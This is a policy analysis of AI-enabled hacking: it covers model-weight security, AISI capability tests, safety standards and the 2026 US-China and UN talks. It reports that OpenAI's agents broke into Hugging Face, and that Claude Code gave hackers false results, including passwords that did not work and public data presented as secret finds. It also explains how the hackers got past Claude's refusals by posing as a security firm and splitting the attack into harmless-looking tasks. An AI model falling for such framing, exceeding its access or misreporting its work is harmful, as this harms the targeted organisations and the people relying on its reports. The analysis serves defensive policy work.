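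**A promise not to steal model weights** is the shortest rule to write but the least likely to hold. Models that can find flaws in an enemy's power grid have military value, so either side could say that the 2015 US-China accord on commercial espionage doesn't cover their weights. China would also want something in return for giving up the chance to copy closed American models, since Americans can already download most of China's best ones.

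Governments will not stop spying on one another's AI projects, and some spying may be useful, because a state that knows what its rival's model can do is less likely to panic. A promise would therefore have a better chance if it let states learn about each other's models but forbade them to copy or alter the weights. It should also forbid states to use or publish weights that someone else has stolen, since otherwise a government could let a criminal gang do the copying.

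Even a clear breach would be hard to repair. In 2013 Australian agents seized documents from a lawyer acting for Timor-Leste in a dispute between the two countries. The International Court of Justice ordered Australia to keep the documents sealed, and Australia later returned them. But a state that returned stolen weights could keep a perfect copy, and the victim would have no way to check.

**A duty to secure** model weights does not depend on trusting potential thieves. Each government would require developers on its territory to protect their most dangerous models to an agreed level. The amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material similarly requires each state to set up its own system for protecting nuclear material from theft. If the agreed level were SL4, the United States would be in breach from the first day, judging by Anthropic's admission and the reviews of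 both companies. The rule would need a transition period, and probably public money or help from intelligence agencies.

China has a reason to demand better security at American companies even though its own spies benefit from weak security, because criminals or a third country could steal the same model and use it to attack Chinese hospitals. Other governments have an even clearer interest, because they would face the stolen model without having had any say in how its developer guarded it. A developer could escape the duty to guard its weights by publishing them, so the rule makes sense only if states also agree on which models are too dangerous to publish.

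**A duty to report** would limit the damage after a theft. In 1986 the Soviet Union took more than two days to announce the Chernobyl accident. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others promptly if a nuclear accident may affect them. A similar rule for weights would require a developer to tell its government, and the government to warn other states, when someone has copied a model with strong hacking abilities. The warning would not have to name the thief, so it would avoid most arguments about attribution.

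Companies would be reluctant to announce a theft, because doing so would embarrass them and might tell the thief what investigators know. A confidential warning to national emergency teams would reduce both problems. The larger weakness is that a developer can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI took a week to notice what its own agents had done at Hugging Face. A developer that does notice a theft still has the model, so it could run it against widely used software and tell the makers which flaws the thief is likely to find.

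## Safety standards for AI models that can hack

The hackers whom Anthropic cut off in 2025 got access to Claude by opening accounts and lying about who they were. They didn't need to steal the model's weights. Safety standards are meant to prevent this kind of misuse.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a campaign in which hackers used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about thirty organisations. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), these included technology and finance companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic made the campaign public on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

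The hackers chose the targets. Claude mapped each network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the data it found by intelligence value. It also kept notes so that another operator could take over. The hackers stepped in at four to six points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from exploring a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, mostly with free programs that security testers commonly use.

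Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such requests. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that the hackers got round this by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

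Anthropic notified the victims and shared its findings with governments. It also built new classifiers to spot similar misuse, according to the National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*.

Several security researchers doubted the account. Anthropic named no victims and published no server addresses or code samples, which other companies would normally use to look for the same attackers. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence" but did not publish its evidence. It also corrected an early statement that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, when the true rate was often several per second. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is also hard to interpret, because Claude's share of the commands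 could be very different from its share of the important decisions.

These doubts are more serious for the attribution to China than for the account of what Claude did. Anthropic could read the hackers' instructions and Claude's replies in its own records, and the later cases in its September 2026 threat report make the first case easier to believe. Outsiders still have no way to check the attribution.

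A safety standard based only on what a model can do by itself would probably have missed this campaign. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, later estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reliably complete hacking tasks that take an expert about 16 minutes. Anthropic released that model two weeks after it noticed the campaign, so the hackers must have used an earlier and probably weaker one. They made up for its limits by choosing the targets and checking the results. Requiring customers who claimed to be a security firm to prove it would have hindered the hackers more directly.

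### How testers measure hacking ability

Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out that AISI has run hacking tests since 2023, so it can compare new models with old ones. AISI uses three main methods.

The simplest test is a "capture the flag" task, like the ones that OpenAI's agents faced in ExploitGym. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level tasks in April 2026. No model could complete any of them a year earlier.

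AISI also estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A doubling time of 8 months multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8 in a year, and one of 4.7 months multiplies it by about 5.9. If a government revised its safety standard once a year, then at the faster rate models would be able to complete tasks almost six times as long by the next revision.

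Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends, but AISI could not say by how much because it had too few hard tasks. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

The most realistic test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to take over step by step. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a small company's network. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial equipment.

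| Reported | Model | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
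| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The older ranges were easy because nobody was defending the network, the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers had left a way in. Zero Energy, which AISI built with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, has stronger defences and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the two models can break into a better-protected network without human help, by routes the designers had not intended.

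The attacks were also cheap. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for hacking, the highest level on its scale, and AISI said its results supported that rating. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that such progress changes the risk for every organisation.

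Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Zero Energy still had no security team watching the network, and that a mistake in its setup gave the model a head start. AISI had also turned off the model's safeguards. Testing without safeguards is the right way to learn what someone who stole the weights could do, but it doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. A standard should call for testing both with and without safeguards.

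Low success rates can also understate the risk from repeated attempts. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and each attempt is independent, it has an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once in five attempts. At Kimi K3's rate of 1 in 10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 65 per cent. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, but a criminal with a thousand possible victims can move on to the next one.

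### Four kinds of standard

Developers and governments have responded in four main ways.

| Standard | Who decides that a model is high-risk | What must be done | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release: Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Give access only to invited organisations | Anthropic; AISI tested the model by invitation | Anthropic can close accounts but faces no set penalty |
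| Removal of training material: Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Moonshot | Remove hacking material before publishing the weights | Moonshot, with its own test | No penalty, and nobody can recall the weights |
| Legal powers: EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | The law, by the amount of computing used in training; the European Commission can add models | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | The Commission | Fines, or removal from the EU market |
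| Voluntary commitments: White House Accord, September 2026 | In practice, each company | Set up a safety team, an outside audit, technical controls and a board review | An auditor that the company hires | No penalty under the Accord |

**Restricted release.** Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous. It gave access to large technology companies and organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own products. This programme is called Project Glasswing (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

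The restriction gave defenders some time, but not much, because one company cannot hold back an ability that its competitors are about to sell. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's original score on The Last Ones within weeks. By the summer, four closed models that anyone could use had solved the same range, according to CAISI (2026), the American government's counterpart to AISI. The testers had switched off safeguards that the public versions have, so ordinary customers would find it harder to repeat the result.

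Mythos Preview also shows why one test before release isn't enough. Its successes on The Last Ones doubled in about a month. Each version had only ten attempts, so some of the increase may be luck, but the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one never did. A developer that keeps training a model should have to test it again.

**Removal of training material.** The Chinese company Moonshot found that its models became better at hacking as it trained them more, although it had not set out to teach them this. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. This method suits an open-weight model, whose users can remove any safeguard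 added after training.

It then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained with the hacking material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

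The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Even so, the model Moonshot published was far better at hacking than the one before it. Much of the skill evidently comes from programming ability, which no developer wants to remove. A criminal could also download the weights and train the model on the missing material. A fair test of an open-weight model would include this training before measuring the model's abilities, but Moonshot measured its 81 per cent success rate without it.

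Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, which few developers have done. It also says, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), that it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit depends on other companies' models, so it rises whenever they improve. If American companies sell a model that can black out a city, this limit would eventually let Moonshot publish one too.

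The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, but can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if its abilities or reach justify it. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks they pose across the EU. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which lists helping with cyberattacks among the risks to assess. The code also gives companies two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious security breach.

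Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and access to a model, appoint independent experts to test it, and order the developer to reduce a risk. If that fails, it can restrict the model or remove it from the EU market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This is the only one of the four standards that an outsider can enforce against an unwilling company. It has two weaknesses when applied to hacking. The amount of computing is a poor guide to a model's skill, as differences in training data separated Moonshot's two versions by almost ten points. The Commission also cannot recall published weights, though it can take a hosted model off the market.

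The Act would hardly have affected the espionage campaign. Its duties for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, about six weeks before Anthropic noticed the hackers, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on sale when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

**Voluntary commitments.** On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's term for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they also promised to guard against AI systems gaining access they should not have.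 The Hugging Face break-in two months earlier involved AI gaining such access.

The Accord had no dates at first. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal safety team, hires an external auditor and announces a timetable for technical safety controls.
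- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The terms set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire one on 31 December, receive no report for a year and still have met every deadline. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to be too harsh. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

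Breaking the promises might still have legal consequences. American consumer law forbids companies from misleading the public, and California already accuses OpenAI of misleading it about safety. Such a case would be easier to make against a company that advertised an audit it never carried out. The White House is also considering making the promises binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

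### The gap between countries

A national standard protects people from a model only if the model's developer has to obey it. A hacker in one country can use a model from another to attack a hospital in a third, whose government had no say in how the model was tested. Even together, the four standards leave gaps. The Accord doesn't bind any Chinese company, and the EU can keep a model off its own market but can't stop someone elsewhere from using it to attack Europe.

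Governments can do little about the release of a foreign model. Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 but had no power to delay the release of its weights. Moonshot released the model as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI reported in a joint assessment on 23 July that it was well behind the best American models. On average it reached step 17 of The Last Ones, while the strongest models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the engine behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control, while the best models did so on 20 flaws on average. But it completed The Last Ones once, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

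AISI has estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If that gap holds, an open model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra could appear in the first half of 2027, and American or European limits on closed models would not apply to it.

In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws, AsiaOne reports. These controls would not restrict hackers inside China. Their effect abroad would depend largely on whether publishing a model's weights counts as exporting it.

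### What an international minimum could contain

An international minimum would not need a world regulator. Each government could apply the same few duties to the developers on its territory:

- **A shared test.** The developer tests a new model on a hardened range with its safeguards off, and tests it again after major changes. If it plans to publish the weights, it first trains the model on hacking material, as a criminal might.
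- **A shared threshold.** A model is high-risk if it takes over the range without human help in any of ten attempts. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would qualify today. Testers replace the range when it becomes too easy.
- **An outside check.** A public institute from another country can repeat the test before the developer releases the model widely or publishes its weights.
- **Checks on customers.** The developer of a high-risk model verifies who is using it for hacking and watches for misuse.
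- **Warnings.** A developer that finds an attack in its records tells the victims and the national emergency teams concerned.

The last duty should apply to every AI agent that a company offers online, even if its model is below the threshold, because the hackers of 2025 did their damage with a model that would have been far below it. For the same reason, a developer should check the identity of anyone who asks an agent to attack a large number of networks, however weak the agent is.

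The joint assessment of Kimi K3 suggests that the outside check is practical. Two governments tested a foreign model within a week, although they could run only a small selection of tests because of how it was hosted. This minimum would mainly add a requirement that China consider such findings before a high-risk model's weights go online. Kimi K3 would probably have passed, since it struggled even with the weakly defended range.

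Shared testing is risky because a realistic range and a model with its safeguards off are useful to anyone planning an attack. A government may therefore not want to give a rival's experts access to either. Institutes could exchange scores and descriptions of the tests while each keeps the range on its own computers. There would still be some doubt about whether the scores were reported honestly, but less than if the developer had tested its own model, as Moonshot did.

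The United States is a bigger obstacle. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the American delegation called for "the rejection of global governance" at the summit in India in February 2026. A list of duties that each country enforces itself would conflict less with that position than a new international agency would, but the United States would still have to turn voluntary commitments into law.

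### Would the limits hold back defenders?

Defenders need the same skills as attackers. To find out whether a flaw in a hospital's software is dangerous, an engineer may have to write code that exploits it, and a filter cannot easily distinguish this engineer from a criminal. The 2025 hackers succeeded by taking advantage of this confusion. If developers respond by refusing all such requests, criminals can switch to an open model or a stolen account, while a hospital that follows the rules loses the model's help.

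Access to AI models is not enough to make defenders as effective as attackers. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. An attacker's agent can fail repeatedly and try again, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network causes the kind of outage it was meant to prevent. Even so, software makers had been releasing fixes at record rates since June, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that restricted models were the cause.

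The usual answer to the objection is to give defenders a model before everyone else gets it. Project Glasswing did this by private invitation. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 made the idea government policy by encouraging developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An earlier draft had proposed 90 days, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the president put off signing it after the industry objected. The order also sets up a clearinghouse for cybersecurity information.

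Thirty days is much too short for a utility that needs a year to install a fix. A fixed period also doesn't account for what early users find. The wait could be longer when they use the model to find serious flaws in equipment that is slow to update.

Foreign defenders get little from the American order, although they use much of the same software. An international minimum could give each country's computer emergency team the same head start. Many governments would not want to share their strongest models with rivals, but they could share information about the flaws those models find, which is what a hospital needs most. A small country without experts to run such a model would also benefit more from a finished fix than from the model itself.

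Governments may also want to use early access for attack. An intelligence agency with a powerful model and a month's lead could look for flaws to exploit and keep them secret. Outsiders cannot easily rule this out, because the White House has kept the framework for its reviews confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a coalition of advocacy groups, asked in September for the framework to be published. The minimum standard should therefore require anyone with early access to report the flaws they find to the software's maker. The NSA reportedly kept secret for more than five years the Windows flaw that NotPetya later used, and told Microsoft only after losing control of its code for exploiting the flaw.

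## The 2026 negotiations: the UN Global Mechanism and the US-China talks

In 2026, governments discussed limits on cyber operations and AI mainly through the UN's Global Mechanism and talks between the US and China. The Global Mechanism is open to every UN member state and covers state conduct in cyberspace. The American and Chinese presidents met three times between May and November, and in September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

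### How the Global Mechanism works

The Mechanism replaced a temporary working group. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Lopez Conte, 2026) analyses that group's debates. The UN had relied on temporary groups since 2004, and from 2019 to 2021 it ran two at once: a small group of experts that the United States favoured and a group open to all members that Russia had proposed. In July 2025 governments agreed on a single permanent forum. It decides by consensus, so any one government can block a decision.

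The Global Mechanism works in five-year cycles, each made up of two two-year phases and a review conference, according to the Association for Progressive Communications' *Fostering gender-responsive approaches and human rights at the UN Global Mechanism*. All members meet in a plenary session for one week each year. Two thematic groups hold more focused discussions, and both are starting with critical infrastructure. Australia and Egypt lead the group on emerging threats and new technology, and Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the group on the basic skills and equipment countries need to protect themselves. Neither group is dedicated to international law, so any argument about new binding rules will mostly take place in the plenary.

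The thematic groups have not produced anything yet because their first meetings are scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. The Mechanism's first detailed discussion of infrastructure will therefore come nine months after its organisational session in March. The groups can only make recommendations, which need consensus approval from the plenary.

Individual governments can also object to outside experts taking part. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a meeting summary that the institute drafted with AI tools and then checked, reports that governments objected to several organisations. Some states complained that the objections deprived the forum of expertise. Others replied that the agreed procedure allows objections and helps keep the discussions from becoming politicised. The complaint is more serious for AI than for most subjects, because companies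 such as Anthropic and OpenAI hold much of the evidence.

### The first plenary, July 2026

Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, chaired the Global Mechanism's first substantive plenary in New York from 20 to 24 July. The delegates adopted an agenda for 2026 and 2027 without objection. López had chosen the leaders of the thematic groups herself, and Nicaragua and Venezuela were among those who argued that all members should choose them.

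Delegates were discussing threats and voluntary norms on 21 July as OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Countries including France, Japan and Brazil described how AI speeds up the search for software flaws and helps attackers with few resources. Several delegations listed hospitals, energy, water, finance and telecommunications as targets, and some added undersea cables, satellites and data centres. The EU, Germany and Thailand stressed ransomware, and speakers cited attacks in Ireland in 2021 and Tonga in 2023. South Korea linked cybercrime to cryptocurrency thefts that fund other illegal activities.

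Another request was that the Mechanism not repeat discussions about AI already under way in other UN bodies. In 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance. Small delegations, such as Kiribati's, cannot follow the same discussion in several bodies.

But leaving AI to those other bodies would create a gap. The panel and the dialogue cover only non-military uses of AI, and the separate talks on autonomous weapons concern systems that can cause deaths in an attack. An army's AI agent that quietly takes control of a foreign water company's computers might fall outside all of them. The Mechanism could avoid most of the duplication by leaving the general safety of AI models to others and dealing only with how states use AI agents against one another's networks. The subject of its group on emerging threats is broad enough to include this without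 a new mandate.

### The dispute over a treaty

Russia first brought information security to the General Assembly in 1998 and has long wanted a binding treaty. It published a draft convention in 2011. In 2023, together with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria, it submitted an outline of a new one.

Russia argues that voluntary norms cannot protect weaker countries from stronger ones. It says existing law, written before the internet, is so open to interpretation that the states with the best hackers can read it as they like. Russia also wants a treaty that requires governments to provide proof when they publicly accuse one another.

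Russia also sees dangers beyond malware. *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026), the Russian newspaper Kommersant's report on the July plenary, emphasizes the use of technology to undermine sovereignty, violate territorial integrity and interfere in internal affairs. On this view, a foreign social media campaign can threaten a government as much as an attack on its power grid, and a treaty should cover both.

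Some of Russia's partners worry instead that applying the law of self-defence and IHL to cyberspace would make war there seem legitimate, as Cuba argued in 2017. The Red Cross answers that IHL limits war without legitimising it, much as its rules on bombing do not encourage bombing.

Most Western governments say that existing international law, beginning with the UN Charter, already binds states in cyberspace, and that the problem is states that break it. They fear that negotiating a new treaty would imply that existing law does not apply, and that a government could then claim it was free to attack until the treaty came into force. They also expect a treaty on "information security" to give governments an excuse to censor their citizens. They add that general principles can be applied to new technology at once, while a detailed treaty might be out of date before enough countries had ratified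 it.

Russia is right that the 2015 norms have done little to restrain anyone, but its own attacks, if the Western attributions are correct, are among the best evidence of that failure. Several Western governments weaken their own position by calling existing law sufficient but being unwilling to explain what it requires. British doubts about whether sovereignty is a binding rule, and American doubts about due diligence, leave their own agencies, or those of other countries, more room to operate. A small country could reasonably conclude that neither side is eager to accept binding limits.

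The UN Convention against Cybercrime shows that Russia can get a treaty through the UN. The General Assembly voted to start negotiations in 2019 over American and European opposition, and adopted the text without a vote in December 2024. The EU and Britain signed it in October 2025, though the United States did not. Adopting a text took five years, even though governments were mainly agreeing to pursue criminals. A treaty that restrained their own armies and intelligence agencies would be harder to negotiate.

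States could adopt the five minimum rules before this dispute ends. Both sides accepted UN reports that leave open the possibility of further binding obligations later. A political commitment could come first if it were specific enough for outsiders to notice a breach. The United States, for example, has resisted a treaty on weapons in orbit that Russia and China have proposed since 2008, but in 2022 it promised not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from the ground. Dozens of countries have since made the same promise. Russia and China have not, which shows the limits of this approach, but anyone with a good radar can tell whether a country has kept the promise because it concerns one visible act.

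### From Beijing to Washington

The United States and China had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, that the conversation drifted into politics and trade. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

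MacCarthy and Schonander think Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 revived the idea of regular talks. Project Glasswing, which gives defenders access to the model, grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. China therefore had good reason to believe that an American model could find flaws in software used by Chinese hospitals and banks, but it could not run the model itself.

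Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI.

Officials prepared the next step alongside trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during economic consultations in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on creating an incident channel. As Treasury secretary, Bessent is an unusual choice to negotiate about cyberattacks because he has no authority over the agencies that carry them out.

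Xi visited the White House on 24 September, and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists the launch of the AI dialogue among the results. Each government published its own account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both governments said the dialogue would cover the "risks and benefits" of AI and that the two countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by" November, while the Chinese government said "in" November. The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese account still uses "AI".

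These differences are small. More importantly, neither quoted passage mentions cyberattacks or infrastructure, and neither defines an incident. Incidents might include an AI agent attacking a power company or a model giving a terrorist instructions for a weapon. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

The summit also produced a plan to improve communication between the two armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they would sign a memorandum on preventing crises. If an AI agent cut off power to an American base, the military channel could be the more useful of the two, because the United States would want to know at once whether China's military was responsible.

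### Shenzhen and the missing dialogue

The two governments said little in public about the planned November dialogue. When a reporter asked on 8 October when it would take place and whether senior officials would attend, China's foreign ministry gave no date and told the reporter to ask the department in charge, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to move forward at the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, and to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that in September Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

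Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's state news agency (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*), Xi said that the two countries should communicate more about the security risks of AI and always keep it under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence". They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The fuller Chinese text, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that communication between the two countries' teams had to keep pace.

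The Chinese account mentions no meeting of the AI dialogue, and Bessent did not mention one when he described the trip the next day, so it is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. It may have happened privately, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced it. An exchange of testing methods requires engineers, though, and the Chinese officials named at the Shenzhen meeting were senior politicians.

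Bessent reported one result that the Chinese account leaves out. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says the presidents agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes the outcome in stronger terms, but its phrase "minimum guardrails" appears in neither the Chinese account nor Bessent's remarks. Until the two governments publish a joint text, the safest reading is that both support human control in general, but only the American side has described a military commitment.

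Even Bessent's version would not cover most of the operations in the earlier cases. Spies carried out several of them, and a spy agency can say its work is not military action. Most also fell well short of "major". Human involvement is a weak limit too if it means only that somebody starts the agent. A general who orders the release of a worm like the one built in Toronto is involved in the decision, even though he cannot choose the worm's victims or call it back.

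Bessent argued in the same interview that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the summit, the United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. China resents such measures. *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026) reported on 16 November that China's foreign ministry, asked about an American deal with nine countries on AI supply chains, had warned against closed and exclusive circles. The talks have so far continued despite these disputes, perhaps because neither side has yet had to give anything up.

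### What an incident channel would need

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reports that, as Bessent explained it, the channel is meant to let either side promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. The article also notes that public statements do not specify who will staff the channel or what will happen after an alert.

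A channel limited to warnings would have worked badly for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until a week after it ended. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, its engineers would have needed a way to ask the US government whether an American company was running the attack, and to get an answer before their own government drew the wrong conclusion.

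The two governments would therefore have to allow questions as well as warnings. Four practical details would make the channel more useful:

- a list of incidents that always justify a message, starting with an AI agent inside the control systems of a power, water or hospital network;
- an office on each side that is open at night and can contact AI companies directly;
- a short deadline for a first answer, even if the answer is only that inquiries have begun;
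- an understanding that a reply is not a legal admission, so that lawyers do not delay it.

The record of earlier channels is somewhat encouraging. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the link between their nuclear risk reduction centres for cyber incidents. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. The message arrived, but nobody can show that it changed what Russia did. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between defence ministers and China declined. A new line will not help if officials refuse to use it when relations are bad, which is when they would need it most. Regular test messages would at least get staff on both sides used to answering.

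### Competing designs for the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to stay modest. Officials and technical experts would meet regularly to share what they know about three dangers: help with hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They would also compare how they test and control their models. The two sides would not trade concessions. Nor would they discuss export controls, Chinese access to American models or China's policy of publishing model weights, because a dispute about any of these could end the talks.

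They contrast this with two more ambitious ideas. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggests a crisis-management mechanism in which the two governments would also define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, model theft and use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that the two countries do not trust each other enough for this yet. They prefer what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each country does what it thinks sensible for its own reasons.

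One proposed model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor China wanted a machine to launch its missiles, so their leaders only had to negotiate when and how to say so. The same method could work for containing AI agents, because each government has its own reasons to fear an agent it cannot stop. It is much less promising for pre-positioning. If the American findings about Volt Typhoon are right, China has decided that secret access to foreign utilities is in its interest, and an exchange of good practice gives it no reason to change its mind. A rule against pre-positioning would need a bargain in which each side gave up something it values. Modest talks may be the only way to reach such a bargain, but holding them does not mean that one has been reached.

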